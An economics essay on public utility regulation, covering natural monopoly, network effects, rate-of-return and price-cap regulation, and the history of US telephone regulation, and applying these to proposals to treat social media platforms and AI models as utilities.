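# Regulating social media platforms as utilities, and what it suggests for AI

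## How utility regulation works and what it is for

Governments use public utility regulation to control the prices, the service and often the number of firms in industries such as electricity, water, railways and telephones. English common law required people in certain "common callings" to meet special duties, chiefly to give adequate service at a reasonable price to anyone who asked, and the colonists carried the idea to America, as Joskow recounts in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly* (2007). The modern American version grew out of the railways. Shippers complained that railways charged them far more per mile where there was no competitor, and in 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to supervise freight rates.

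Legislators and scholars have argued for years that governments should treat the largest social media platforms, such as Facebook, somewhat like utilities, and the European Union has already imposed some utility-style rules on them. Similar proposals now exist for AI models. Much of the argument concerns power over public debate. The economic part has two main aims, static efficiency and consumer surplus. Static efficiency means getting the greatest total value from the products and technology that exist today, so that no sale worth more than it costs is lost. Consumer surplus is the most that users would pay for a service minus what they do pay. A rule that serves one of these aims often serves the other, but it can also serve one without serving the other at all. Neither aim includes dynamic efficiency, which means getting the greatest value over time, counting new and better products and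 lower costs.

### Natural monopoly and network effects

The textbook reason for regulating an industry, instead of leaving it to competition, is natural monopoly: one firm can serve the whole market at lower total cost than two or more. Write C(Q) for the cost of producing Q units. The industry is a natural monopoly if, however one splits Q into Q1 and Q2,

C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

and if this holds for every quantity that buyers might want. The usual cause is a large fixed cost. A water company must lay its mains before it sells a litre, and a second company would have to lay them again. If the fixed cost is F and each unit costs a further c, the average cost of a unit is F/Q + c, which falls for as long as the firm grows.

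Falling average cost guarantees a natural monopoly, but an industry can be one without it. Joskow gives the example of a firm whose total cost of producing q units is 1 + q². Its average cost rises once it makes more than one unit, yet a single firm remains cheaper than two up to about 1.41 units, because a second firm would have to pay its own fixed cost for very little output. Similarly, a gas distributor may gain nothing from growing beyond, say, three million customers, but running two sets of pipes down the same street would still be wasteful. Joskow found "surprisingly little" empirical work on whether the industries commonly called natural monopolies meet the definition.

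People often confuse network effects with economies of scale. A network effect is a rise in the value of a service to each user when more people use it. It works through demand, so one firm can end up with the whole market even if ten firms could supply the service just as cheaply. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) gives the telephone as an example of a direct effect, since a phone is worth more when more households have one. Its example of an indirect effect is a computer, which is worth more when many people own the same kind because more software gets written for it. In the paper's model, if buyers expect a seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it then does dominate. The same costs and tastes can therefore support one firm or several, depending on what people believe at the start.

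Natural monopolies and network effects call for different remedies. Splitting up a natural monopoly duplicates its fixed cost. Where the problem is a network effect, a regulator can instead connect the firms so that each firm's customers can reach everyone else's. In Katz and Shapiro's model, full compatibility among many firms brings the market close to perfect competition. They also found that a firm with a large network or a strong reputation will tend to oppose compatibility even when it would raise total welfare, while small firms will tend to want it even in some cases where it costs more than it is worth. A firm's position on compatibility is therefore not good evidence of its merits. Their model covers a single period, so it cannot show how compatibility affects later improvement.

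A firm can have both natural monopoly and network effects, or neither in a form that calls for regulation. Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, lists the two separately among the traits that weaken competition in utility industries, along with high switching costs. McNish (2025), in *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem*, points out that almost all software would meet the cost test for natural monopoly, because it is expensive to write and nearly free to copy. Most software markets still have workable competition, because the products differ and buyers care about the differences. McNish argues that a natural monopoly is worth regulating only if its product is much the same whoever supplies it.

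### The regulator's tools

In the United States the usual regulator is an independent commission with a staff of engineers, accountants and economists. Governments elsewhere long preferred to own the utility outright. Between them they have used these tools:

- Rate regulation: a public body controls the firm's prices, usually by adding up its costs and a permitted return on its capital.
- Price cap: the regulator sets a ceiling that moves with inflation and expected savings, and the firm keeps anything it saves beyond that.
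- Duty to serve: the firm must supply every eligible customer who will pay the published price.
- Nondiscrimination rule: the firm must serve similar customers on the same terms, which transport and telephone law calls common carriage.
- Access duty: the firm must let other firms, including rivals, use a facility or service on set terms.
- Interoperability duty: the firm must let its users communicate with users of other services.
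- Separation: the firm may not also own businesses that compete for the use of its network.
- Limits on entry: only licensed firms may serve the market.
- Quality standards: the regulator sets minimum levels of reliability and safety.
- Franchise bidding: firms compete for the sole right to serve a territory, and the lowest price wins.
- Public ownership: the state runs the service itself.

Few industries have been subject to everything on the list. Such regulation also proves little about an industry's costs. For example, American governments regulated prices and entry in trucking, where nobody has found a natural monopoly, and Joskow notes that regulators have sometimes restricted entry to keep prices up.

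### A worked example

Suppose a service has 100 potential customers, each of whom wants one unit. One would pay about $100, the next about $99, and so on down to nothing, so the price at which a firm can sell Q units is P = 100 − Q. Each unit costs $20 to supply, and a network costs $1,200 regardless of how many customers it serves. The service is a natural monopoly because one firm can serve 60 customers for $2,400, while two firms that split them would each need a network and would spend $3,600 in total.

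Without regulation, the firm charges 60 and sells 40 units. To sell one more, it would have to cut its price, and it would lose as much on existing customers as it gained from the new one. It earns 1,600 above its running costs and 400 after the fixed cost. The 40 buyers value the service at between 60 and 100, and their consumer surplus is 800. Another 40 people would pay more than the 20 it costs to serve them but less than 60, so they go without. The resulting loss of value, called deadweight loss, is also 800.

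Competition cannot fix this. If two identical firms each chose how much to sell, each would sell about 27 units at a price of about 47 and earn about 711 before its fixed cost of 1,200. Both would lose money, so one would leave and the price would return to 60.

A regulator can instead choose the lowest price at which the firm breaks even. Here that price is 40, because 60 customers buy at 40 and the average cost of serving them is also 40. Consumer surplus rises to 1,800 and deadweight loss falls to 200. Traditional rate regulation aims for roughly this price.

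The regulator could lower the price further, to 20, which is the cost of one more unit. Then 80 people buy, consumer surplus reaches 3,200, and everyone willing to pay the cost of serving them is served. But the firm loses its whole fixed cost of 1,200. The obvious way to cover that loss is a subsidy from taxpayers, but taxes do damage of their own by discouraging whatever they fall on. Moving the price from 40 to 20 recovers 200 of value, so the subsidy is worth paying only if raising 1,200 in tax wastes less than 200, or about 17 cents on the dollar. Often the government isn't allowed to pay a subsidy at all. In *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy*, Wei and Zou (2025) cite the ferry operator that served Corsica with a French subsidy per passenger. The European Commission ruled the subsidy inadmissible, and the company had to repay €220 million.

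| Pricing | Price | Units sold | Consumer surplus | Profit | Total value | Deadweight loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregulated monopoly, one price | 60 | 40 | 800 | 400 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Price equal to average cost | 40 | 60 | 1,800 | 0 | 1,800 | 200 |
| Price equal to marginal cost | 20 | 80 | 3,200 | −1,200 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Each buyer pays his or her maximum | 20 to 100 | 80 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

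This assumes that the regulator knows the firm's costs, which it usually has to learn from the firm. In the example, the regulated price is very sensitive to the reported cost. If the company persuades the commission that a unit costs 30 to supply when it really costs 20, the break-even price comes out at 60. That is what the unregulated monopolist would have charged, so users gain nothing from the regulation.

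Wei and Zou study how to regulate a firm when the regulator does not know its cost per unit and can tax but not subsidise it. Sometimes the best policy is to leave the firm alone, which is more likely when demand responds little to price, when high costs are common, or when the regulator cares less about moving money from the firm to its customers. In other cases, they show that under fairly simple conditions the best policy is a soft price cap, which imposes no tax up to a benchmark price and a tax that rises with the price above it. A hard cap set too low would drive out a firm with high costs.

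Regulators can also set prices too low. Once a company has spent its money on pipes or cables, a regulator could cut the price until it covered only running costs, and the company would keep operating because it cannot dig the pipes up and sell them. Investors can foresee this, and Joskow counts legal protection against it as a central feature of the systems that have attracted enough investment. Even a well-protected company may spend badly. American telephone regulation is the standard example of how basing prices on costs can distort what a company invests in.

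### Where the two aims part

In the last row of the table, a monopolist knows the most each person would pay and charges exactly that. It sells to all 80 people worth serving, so the outcome is statically efficient, as good on that measure as a price of 20. But consumer surplus is zero, because each buyer would have been just as well off without the service.

Which outcome is better depends on how much a dollar of profit counts relative to a dollar of benefit to users. Wei and Zou give profit a weight in the regulator's objective, ranging from zero, where only consumer surplus counts, to one, where the regulator maximizes total value. In the worked example, the discriminating monopolist produces a better outcome than average-cost pricing only if that weight is above 0.9. Joskow reads most regulatory law as giving consumer surplus more weight than the producer's, so long as the firm can cover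 its costs.

A regulator who knew the firm's costs could have both by letting the company charge personal prices, taxing away the 2,000 of profit and giving the money back to the public, who would then be 200 better off than under the average-cost price. This scheme fails if the regulator can't see the firm's costs, and Yang (2026), in *Screening Frontiers*, works out what the regulator can still achieve in that case. In his model, the monopolist has enough data to know how much each consumer values the product and, if unregulated, takes the entire surplus. The regulator offers it a menu of pricing rules, each with a tax or subsidy attached.

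The best regulation depends on how the cost of serving customers varies with what they would pay. If eager customers cost no more to serve than others, or if the cost rises less than in proportion to what they would pay, a single price for everyone is best and the data are of no use to the regulator. If the cost rises more than in proportion, as it might in insurance or lending, where the keenest customers can be the riskiest, the regulator does better to allow personal prices and return the gain to consumers through taxes. The firm then serves people who would pay little but cost little to serve, and may turn away those who want the service most. The single-price result applies to the worked example if we ignore its fixed cost, because every customer costs the same 20 to serve.

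Yang's regulator can tax, but many real regulators can only forbid, which is a cruder tool. If the monopolist is banned from setting personalized prices but can still choose a single price, it charges 60. Consumers gain 800 and total value falls by 800. Strack and K. H. Yang (2025), in *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing*, found a similar trade-off when a rule bars the seller from using some of what it knows about each buyer. Consumers in general keep some surplus, but the firm refuses some people who were worth serving. In the case they illustrate, the surplus goes to buyers who place a middling value on the product, while those who value it most still pay their full value and those who value it least get nothing.

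Real price discrimination is never as perfect as in the table. Cruder versions can leave consumers better or worse off than a single price would, and it can be hard to tell which has happened. *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (2026) considers an analyst who sees only a monopolist's prices and quantities in two periods. The analyst can sometimes tell from those figures whether consumers gained or lost from discrimination, but sometimes the figures are consistent with either. This is a practical problem for legislators, several of whom are considering bills on personalised pricing.

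### Adding time

So far, nothing in the example has improved over time. But the strongest worry about utility regulation has always been that a firm with capped profits will stop trying to improve its service, leaving users who save money now worse off later.

Suppose the unregulated monopolist reinvests and improves its service each year, so that the most anyone would pay grows by 10% annually, from 100 in year 0 to 110 in year 1, 121 in year 2 and so on. Suppose the firm under average-cost regulation improves nothing. Users of the regulated service gain 1,800 every year. Users of the monopoly gain 800 in year 0, about 1,599 in year 3 and about 1,997 in year 4, the first year in which they gain more than users of the regulated service. Their total gain is still smaller at the end of year 6, at about 12,258 against 12,600, but by the end of year 7 it is larger, at about 16,081 against 14,400.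 These totals count a gain in year 7 as equal to a gain today.

The two aims also lead to different conclusions here. When profit is counted along with consumer surplus, the monopoly is already ahead in year 1, with a total value of about 1,838 compared with 1,800 under regulation. Someone who cares about total value would therefore give up on regulation three years before someone who cares only about users, even if they agreed on all the facts.

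Both growth rates are made up, and the result depends heavily on them. If the monopoly improved at 3% a year, its users would not pull ahead until year 12. If it improved at 10% and the regulated firm at 5%, they would not pull ahead until year 13. A user who expects to change services in three years should prefer regulation in all of these cases.

Theory does not settle what the rates should be. Joskow concludes that a monopoly may have too much or too little incentive to invest in research, depending on whether rivals threaten it and how easily they could copy its discoveries. Price control on new products can make the problem worse, though a regulator can also let the firm recover research costs through its prices. Some important innovation also happens in other companies. Sitaraman argues that reliable utility service at fair prices encourages investment in the businesses that depend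 on it, which would make regulation a source of growth. The evidence has to come from what happened to telephones, Meta's services and the firms that European rules were meant to help.

### When the service is free

Facebook charges its users nothing, which complicates the first step of utility regulation. Theodore Kury, a utility economist at the University of Florida, concluded on the Inforrm blog (2023) that the traditional fear of exorbitant rates does not apply to such companies. He is right about monetary charges, but users hand over attention and personal data, and a platform without serious rivals can demand more of both. McNish uses the term "attentional prices", which fall when a service carries fewer advertisements or makes less use of addictive content.

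Advertisers are customers too, and they do pay in money. A social network that sells advertising is a two-sided platform, meaning that it serves two groups and sets a price for each. Rochet and Tirole (2003), in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, observed that such businesses have to "get both sides of the market on board" and may favor one side at the expense of the other. Their later paper, *Two-Sided Markets* (2005), defines a market as two-sided if the amount of business depends on how the total charge is divided between the two sides as well as on its size, so that shifting a dollar of the charge from users to advertisers changes how much business gets done.

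If each user in the worked example brings in 120 from advertisers, the monopolist's best price to users is exactly zero, and all 100 people join. A cap of 40 on the user price then has no effect, although the firm makes a profit of 8,800. Break-even regulation, taken literally, would require the firm to pay each user 88, which would encourage people to open false accounts.

Now suppose that the advertisements annoy each user as much as a fee of 30 would. The service is still free, 70 people join, and their surplus is 2,450. A rule that halved the annoyance would bring in 15 more people and raise the surplus to about 3,613, a large gain with no change in the fee. Whether total value also rose would depend on how much the advertisers lost. The regulator also can't protect users and advertisers separately. A cap on advertising rates would help advertisers, who would then want to buy more space,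 and users would probably see more advertisements.

Consumer surplus is also hard to measure when a service is free. It is what people would pay minus what they do pay, and economists normally estimate the first part by observing how sales change with price. They can't do this when the price is fixed at zero, so researchers have instead asked people how much money they would need to be paid to give up Facebook. Duties of access, equal treatment and interoperability partly avoid this problem, because a regulator can order a company to connect to its rivals without first deciding what its service should cost.

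## Telephone regulation in the United States

AT&T ran most of the American telephone network for most of the twentieth century. Its Bell System included the long-distance lines, the local telephone companies in most large cities, a manufacturing business and a research laboratory. Policymakers considered telephone service a natural monopoly, so they controlled AT&T's prices and discouraged rivals. State commissions set local rates, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which Congress created in 1934, oversaw interstate rates.

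Supporters of utility rules for social media can point to a telephone network that reached almost every home, and to the duty to connect with rivals, which later opened that network to competition. Opponents can point to inventions that reached the public years late, and to a costly attempt in the 1990s to create competition by making the Bell companies lease out parts of their networks.

### How a commission set the price

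A commission set prices in a rate case, a public hearing much like a trial. As Joskow describes it, the commission first worked out how much total revenue the company needed, then decided how much of it each kind of customer should pay.

To find the total, the commission's staff began with operating costs such as wages and repairs. They excluded spending they thought improper, such as baseball tickets for the chief executive's family. Next they valued the company's plant. Early commissions tried to estimate its current market value, and some companies responded by trading assets back and forth at inflated prices. In 1923 Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis proposed a simpler method, which was to subtract depreciation from what the company had originally and prudently spent. This had become the usual method by the end of the Second World War. The resulting figure is called the rate base.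 The commission let the company earn a percentage of it, called the allowed return, which was supposed to match the company's cost of capital, the return investors require before they will invest.

Suppose a company built its network ten years ago for $1 billion and is writing off the cost over 25 years. It has written off $400 million, so its rate base is $600 million. Half its money comes from lenders who charge 6% and half from shareholders who require 10%, so its cost of capital is 8%.

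| Item | How the commission finds it | $ million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | Company's accounts, less disallowed spending | 180 |
| Depreciation | 1,000 ÷ 25 | 40 |
| Return | 8% of 600 | 48 |
| Taxes | Company's accounts | 32 |
| Revenue requirement | Sum of the above | 300 |

With a million subscribers, the company may collect an average of $25 a month from each. That price stays in force until the next rate case, which might be years away. The company keeps any savings from cutting its costs in the meantime, so the system gave companies more incentive to control costs than its critics suggest.

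### Why the company might overbuild

A commission can only estimate a company's cost of capital, and it is safer to estimate too high, because the company may stop investing if the estimate is too low. In *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, Averch and Johnson (1962) worked out what a monopoly will do if its allowed return is above its cost of capital but below what it would earn without regulation.

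Call the allowed return s and the cost of capital r. After paying its workers and its investors, the company may keep at most s − r for every dollar of capital it employs. If the limit binds, the company can earn more only by employing more capital. It will therefore go on buying equipment after it has become cheaper to hire people instead. The model gives this condition for where it stops:

labor that one more dollar of capital replaces = r/w − [λ/(1 − λ)] × (s − r)/w

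Here w is the wage, and λ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the extra profit the company would make if the regulator loosened the limit by a dollar. A company minimizing its costs would stop at r/w, where a dollar buys as much output from equipment as from labor. Since s is greater than r, the last term is a deduction, so the regulated company acts as if capital were cheaper than it is.

Suppose the commission allows the company a 10% return on capital that costs 8%. The company could buy a $10 million automatic exchange that would save $700,000 a year in wages. Ignoring depreciation, the exchange costs $800,000 a year to finance, so an unregulated company would not buy it. The regulated company may charge customers $1 million a year for the exchange, less the $700,000 it saves in wages. Its customers pay $300,000 a year more, its shareholders gain $200,000, and $100,000 is wasted.

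Averch and Johnson also found that such a company has a reason to expand into other regulated markets even at a loss, because the capital it uses there enlarges its rate base. The company could then drive out rivals whose costs were lower. Averch and Johnson applied the model to the telephone and telegraph industry and thought it helped explain what they saw.

The theory has held up less well as a description of what went wrong. Joskow notes that empirical tests had little success, that the model assumes a regulator who knows almost nothing about the company, and that most of the waste that researchers found came from slack management. Regulators also couldn't fix the problem by cutting the allowed return to just above the cost of capital, because in the model the distortion gets worse as the gap narrows. According to an article in the Cato Institute's archive, they had a cruder protection,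 which was to make interstate telephone companies get permission before adding to their transmission networks, partly to stop them from overinvesting at their customers' expense. Such a requirement can also delay things that people want.

### Price caps

Starting in the 1980s, regulators in Britain and then the United States adopted price caps. Each year the price may change by inflation minus X, where X is the savings the regulator expects. If the starting price is $25, inflation is 3% and X is 5%, next year's price is $24.50. When the FCC capped AT&T's prices, it set X by adding a "customer dividend" to the industry's past productivity growth.

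Under a price cap, a dollar saved on equipment is worth as much to the company as a dollar saved on labor. The automatic exchange would now lose the company $100,000 a year, so the company wouldn't buy it. The commission also no longer has to audit every expense each time the price changes.

Price caps have problems too. A cap high enough to keep a high-cost company in business lets a low-cost one overcharge. To limit this, regulators usually reset the price to actual costs every five years or so. This makes a saving in the first year worth much more to the company than one in the fourth, and British utilities did make their biggest cuts early in each period. A company can also save money by letting its service deteriorate, so regulators have had to add quality standards. Joskow points out that in practice caps often cover only operating costs, while regulators still treat capital the old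 way, which could bring back the bias toward equipment.

The evidence from American telephone companies mildly favors alternatives to rate-of-return regulation. Joskow cites Ai and Sappington's study of state regulation between 1986 and 1999, which found that companies modernized their networks more under price caps than under rate-of-return regulation, but that profit and total investment did not differ significantly. *Telecommunications Regulation and New Services*, a study of Indiana, found that after the state moved away from rate-of-return regulation, new services appeared at three times the old rate and the expected delay in approving them almost disappeared.

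### What delay cost

The best-known attempt to estimate the cost of such delays is Hausman (1997), *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*. Hausman treats an unavailable service as one priced so high that nobody buys it. He estimates a demand curve from sales after the launch, extends it up to the price at which demand would be zero, and measures the area under the curve and above the price people paid. This area is the consumer surplus they would have missed without the service.

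Hausman estimated the value of voice mail from sales by local telephone companies in eighteen states between 1991 and 1994. Where the price was 1% higher, about 1.6% fewer people subscribed. If the demand curve is a straight line, the last subscriber drops out at about $13 a month, compared with an average price of $8. The average subscriber then gains about $2.50 a month, or roughly $480 million a year for 16 million subscribers. Hausman preferred a curved line, which gave $1.27 billion a year, and his highest estimate was $2.1 billion.

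In 1981 AT&T asked to offer voice mail as part of its ordinary service. The FCC refused because it wanted the new service kept separate and feared that AT&T would shift some of the cost onto telephone customers, which is close to what Averch and Johnson had predicted. AT&T said that redesigning voice mail as a separate service would take three years. Then the court decree that broke up the company prohibited its former local subsidiaries from offering information services, and voice mail did not arrive until 1990. The decree caused part of the delay, which Hausman puts at about ten years in his introduction but at five to seven in his detailed account.

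The figures for mobile telephones are far larger. The technology was ready in the early 1970s, but American service began only in 1983, after the FCC had spent years unable to decide who should get the radio frequencies. Scandinavia and Japan had service first, using equipment that AT&T's laboratory had invented. Hausman used prices in the thirty largest metropolitan areas to estimate that mobile service was worth between $24 billion and $50 billion a year to its users by the mid-1990s. He also estimated that if service had already been available for ten years by 1983, it would have been worth $33.5 billion that year with prices 50% higher than in 1994, or $16.7 billion if demand was also half as high. He put the total cost of the delay at close to $100 billion.

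All of these figures depend on the shape of the demand curve at prices nobody ever paid. In a published comment, the economist Ariel Pakes objected that Hausman had left out rival products such as answering machines, but he found the lower estimates convincing and called the paper a "wake-up" call for the FCC. Gregory Rosston, then an FCC economist, was more doubtful. He argued that an earlier service would have cost much more than Hausman assumed, since a handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991. An earlier decision would also have given the frequencies to a single operator, whereas by 1981 the FCC had settled on two.

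The two economists also disagreed about what the FCC had been protecting. Hausman calculated that if AT&T had shifted voice mail costs onto telephone bills, the efficiency loss would have been under $100,000, because people hardly use the telephone less when it costs more. Rosston accepted that the efficiency loss was probably small but warned of large transfers from customers to companies. Such transfers are a concern for anyone who cares about consumer surplus, but they would have had to be very large to outweigh the value of voice mail.

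Hausman's estimates are strong evidence against making a company get permission for each new product, but much weaker evidence against the other utility rules. Governments have to allocate radio frequencies even where they regulate nothing else about telephones, and a rule that a platform must treat its customers equally would not delay a new feature in the same way. But the voice mail case shows how price control can lead a regulator to restrict products, since a company whose prices are based on its costs has a reason to shift costs between services.

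### What users gained

Nuechterlein and Shelanski, who both worked at the FCC around 2000, write in *Lessons from Telecom Regulation for Tech Competition Policy* (2025) that nearly every American household had a landline by 1996. Regulators had helped by keeping local rates low, long-distance rates high, and rural rates lower than the cost of rural lines would justify. Local and long-distance calls used the same wires, so regulators could justify almost any division of the wires' cost between the two.

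It is hard to say how many homes this policy connected. If demand for a basic line barely responds to price, most of the people who enjoyed cheap local service would have had a telephone anyway. They saved money at the expense of long-distance callers, who made fewer calls than they would have at prices closer to cost. Joskow observes that efficient pricing would have done the opposite, charging more for local service and less for long-distance calls. The policy served one of the two aims of utility regulation but somewhat undermined the other, although in rural areas it probably connected people whom a private company would have left out.

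Until 1962, economists mostly assumed that utility regulation lowers prices overall. That year, George Stigler and Claire Friedland tested the assumption on electricity. In the early 1920s, about a third of the states did not yet regulate electricity rates. They compared prices in those states with prices in the rest, allowing for income, urbanization, fuel prices and the share of cheap hydroelectric power. The difference was under 5% and statistically weak. They concluded that electric companies had little power to overcharge even without regulation, because customers and capital could go elsewhere.

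Many economists became more skeptical of regulation after this, but the figure was wrong. Sam Peltzman, writing in the Chicago Booth Review (1993), reported that Stigler and Friedland had miscoded the variable for regulation and used the wrong kind of logarithm. After he corrected both mistakes, regulation appeared to have lowered prices by about a fourth and raised output by more than half. The result was still statistically weak, so the data are consistent with either a large benefit to users or none. States also chose whether to regulate, and those that did may have differed in ways the study did not account for.

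Duso (2001), in *Lobbying and Regulation in a Political Economy*, tried to deal with that problem for American mobile telephones by modeling how companies lobbied over regulation. He found that states that regulated mobile prices did not significantly reduce them. But mobile companies already faced some competition, so this is weak evidence of how price control affects a monopoly.

### The breakup and equal access

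The case for a duty to connect is stronger. In the 1970s MCI began selling long-distance service between large cities, where there was enough traffic to support a second network. Without access to the Bell System's local lines, MCI's customers could have called only each other. The Bell companies refused to connect MCI or made connecting needlessly difficult, and regulators and courts forced them to provide the connections.

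The Justice Department wanted to remove the motive as well. The 1982 decree that settled the department's antitrust suit required AT&T to give up its local telephone companies, which it did in 1984. The decree also required the local companies to give every long-distance carrier connections equal in type, quality and price to AT&T's. Until then, MCI's customers usually had to dial a local number and an access code before the number they were calling, while AT&T's customers dialed only a 1 first. With equal access, customers could choose any carrier in advance and reach it by dialing 1.

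The decree left each local company with a monopoly in its own area. Connection alone could not change that, because a new company would still have had to lay a wire to every house. This could be worthwhile in a dense business district but rarely was in a suburb.

### The 1996 Act and leasing

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 was meant to bring competition to local service as well. It let customers keep their telephone numbers when they changed companies, which Nuechterlein and Shelanski count as a clear success, although the companies had to upgrade their networks. The Act also required the established local companies to lease parts of their networks to rivals at regulated prices. A rival could lease the wire to a customer's house and, under the FCC's broad reading of the law, everything else it needed.

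The FCC based the rent on the cost of providing the same facilities with current technology, regardless of what the owner had paid. Hausman, who had testified for the local companies, argued that this would discourage investment. A switch that cost $200 per line in the late 1980s cost $70 or less by 1997, so a company that had sensibly bought one at the old price would never recover the difference.

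He also objected that rivals could wait to see which new services succeeded. Suppose a company spends $100 million on each of two services and one fails. The other has to earn back $200 million, but if rivals can buy it at cost, it will earn only $100 million. Hausman calculated that a fair rent would have to count the investment at more than three times its cost, to pay the owner for the risk of investing in equipment it could not move or resell. Rosston replied that the FCC's rules did let states allow for risk. Pakes thought Hausman was probably right about the direction of the effect, but noted that much of the innovation came from equipment makers, who could still charge what they liked.

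The local companies fought the rules in court for eight years. The Supreme Court upheld the pricing method in 2002, but judges repeatedly found that the FCC had made the companies share too much of their networks. A federal appeals court complained in 2002 of "completely synthetic competition", and in 2004 it threw out much of the FCC's third attempt at the rules. That December the FCC stopped requiring the companies to lease their switches to rivals for residential service, and it gave rivals a year to move existing customers. This ended the arrangement that had let rivals sell home telephone service without owning any network.

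By then customers were leaving anyway. In 1996 there were about 16 mobile subscriptions for every 100 Americans, and within five years the number had nearly tripled. Cable companies began selling telephone service over their own lines. Only about a quarter of households now have a landline. Nuechterlein and Shelanski conclude that real competition came from companies that built networks, and that the leasing rules mainly produced uncertainty and legal bills. They don't estimate how much customers of the leasing companies saved, so they don't show that users were worse off in those years.

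European data support the worry about investment. Grajek and Röller (2012), in *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*, studied more than 70 fixed-line operators in 20 countries over ten years and found that access regulation reduced investment by individual companies and by the industry as a whole. Some of that reduction may have been harmless, since a rival that leases a line doesn't have to build a second one. But if access regulation also delays a better network, users can lose more than they saved on the old one.

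### Two readings for technology companies

Nuechterlein and Shelanski think interconnection was clearly right for telephones, because hardly anyone would have paid for two lines to reach two sets of people. The case is weaker for messaging services, because someone with a smartphone can use several at once. When AOL merged with Time Warner in 2001, the FCC required it to connect its instant messaging to other services. The FCC lifted the requirement in 2003 because many people were using several services. Nuechterlein and Shelanski consider a similar requirement debatable for messaging apps today and far harder to design for social networks, which differ in what users can share and with whom.

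They favor helping users take their data when they leave a service, if the benefit exceeds the cost. They are most skeptical of making large companies share data or other assets with rivals, which they compare to the leasing rules. A rival that can use another company's assets has less reason to build something better. However, the analogy is weaker where rivals have no other way to enter the market. Mobile and cable companies could reach people's homes without the telephone company's wires, but a new search engine may have no comparable substitute for the data that Google gets from its users.

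Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) views the 1996 Act more favorably. It praises Congress for not trying to predict the technology and for concentrating on chokepoints, where an established company could keep others out. It recommends the same approach for AI, starting with a duty to offer computing power and models to others on fair and equal terms. But it concedes that in the long run "scale won", as telephone, cable and broadcasting companies merged into a few large ones.

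Both accounts support stopping a dominant network from cutting off its rivals, but they differ over access to the network's assets. Renting a company's computing power or its model is more like leasing its switches than like connecting a call, so the most relevant evidence is what happened to the leasing rules, which the Brookings piece does not discuss.

On January 2, 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's attempt to regulate broadband as a common carrier, ending the federal net neutrality rules against blocking or slowing lawful internet traffic. The court held that broadband is legally an "information service," so the FCC could not impose common-carrier duties on it.

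## Proposals to regulate social media as a public utility

While the FCC and the courts argued over broadband, some writers proposed similar rules for websites. In 2010 the social media researcher danah boyd wrote that Facebook was turning into a utility and that regulation would follow. The internet scholar Zeynep Tufekci called Facebook and Google natural monopolies because of their network effects. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain had already suggested that a platform which invites outside developers to build on it should have to keep treating them equally. In 2012 Philip Howard proposed in Slate that the government nationalize Facebook. Thierer collected these proposals in *The Perils of Classifying Social Media Platforms as Public Utilities* to argue against them, and observed that many of their proponents cared more about privacy than about prices.

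### One network or several

Weyl and White (2014) made a more economic case in *Let the Right “One” Win*. They think a company with a better service can overcome network effects by losing money on its first users, when its network is nearly empty, and earning it back once the network is full. This would address the usual worry that network effects trap people on an inferior service because nobody wants to leave before their friends do.

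Suppose each user values a new network at $5 a month plus $1 for every friend who is on it, and the company charges $1 per friend. A user with no friends there pays nothing and gains $5, while a user with ten friends there pays $10 and also gains $5. Users don't have to guess who else will join, so they have no reason to wait before joining. Weyl and White call this insulation. Firms can only approximate it, because users differ in how much they value having friends on the network. For example, Facebook began by offering Harvard students a service without advertisements, and in China Alibaba and Tencent paid both drivers and passengers to use their taxi apps.

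If companies can do this, lock-in is less of a danger, but the market may split between networks when a single one would be better. A profitable network attracts rivals, and every user a rival wins makes the first network less useful to the people still on it. Suppose 100 people each gain 10 cents from every other person on their network. On a single network, they gain $990 in total. On two separate networks of 50, they gain only $490. Weyl and White report that in a standard model of platform competition, the market settles on one network only when network effects are three to four times as strong as they need to be for one network to be best.

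They conclude that governments should help the best platform win quickly and then regulate it. They suggest that governments subsidize the use of platforms, be slower to punish below-cost pricing, and be tougher on collusion and on start-ups that enter a market only to be bought. They think the real choice for many platforms is between a regulated monopoly and an unregulated one.

But they want rules that cost the company little, such as equal treatment of content and disclosure of how it uses personal data, rather than the rate regulation applied to telephone companies. Their reason is that a company accepts early losses in the hope of earning monopoly profits later. This argument supports treating a dominant network as a utility in some respects, but it is also an argument against capping its profits.

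Weyl and White acknowledge having very little empirical evidence, and their result depends on what users want. If each of the two smaller networks suited its own members better, by $6 a person, the split would add $600, and the total of $1,090 would exceed the value of the single network. If all 100 people joined both networks, they would lose only time. Weyl and White also assume that the networks cannot connect with each other, and they call this assumption crucial. If networks can connect, as telephone companies can, requiring them to do so would keep most of the benefit of a single network without protecting a monopoly. Weyl and White doubted that Facebook could do this without losing much of its value.

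Insulation is also harder when the established service is free. To undercut Facebook's price, a newcomer would have to pay people to join, and Tirole (2022), in *Competition and the Industrial Challenge for the Digital Age*, points out that bots posing as users would collect the money. The newcomer could show fewer advertisements instead, but once it shows none, it has nothing left to cut. Google had plenty of money to spend on Google+, the social network it opened in 2011, but closed it to consumers in 2019. Google+ may have been no better than Facebook, in which case its failure does not contradict Weyl and White, but it does show that being able to afford years of losses isn't enough.

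### Rules for democracy

In *Utilities for Democracy*, Simons and Ghosh (2020) call Facebook and Google utilities for a different reason: their algorithms influence what news people see and how they argue about it. They take no position on whether either company is a natural monopoly. They rely on *Munn v. Illinois*, an 1877 case in which the Supreme Court let Illinois limit the price of storing grain because the business was "affected with a public interest". Reformers once applied this idea so widely that in 1926 the economist John Maurice Clark counted flood prevention, labor law and the Federal Reserve as public utilities. A test that broad can justify regulating almost any important company, but it gives little help in choosing the rules.

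*Munn* was about a price, but none of the four duties that Simons and Ghosh propose sets one.

| Duty | What it would require | Likely effect on consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Public values | Equal access, nondiscrimination, safety and privacy | Privacy rules raise it if users care enough about privacy; nondiscrimination mainly moves benefits between users |
| Transparency | Explaining how the algorithms rank things, and giving data to regulators | Small, unless users can act on the information by switching |
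| Firewalls | Separating the advertising business from decisions about public debate | Positive if the feed improves when it no longer has to sell attention |
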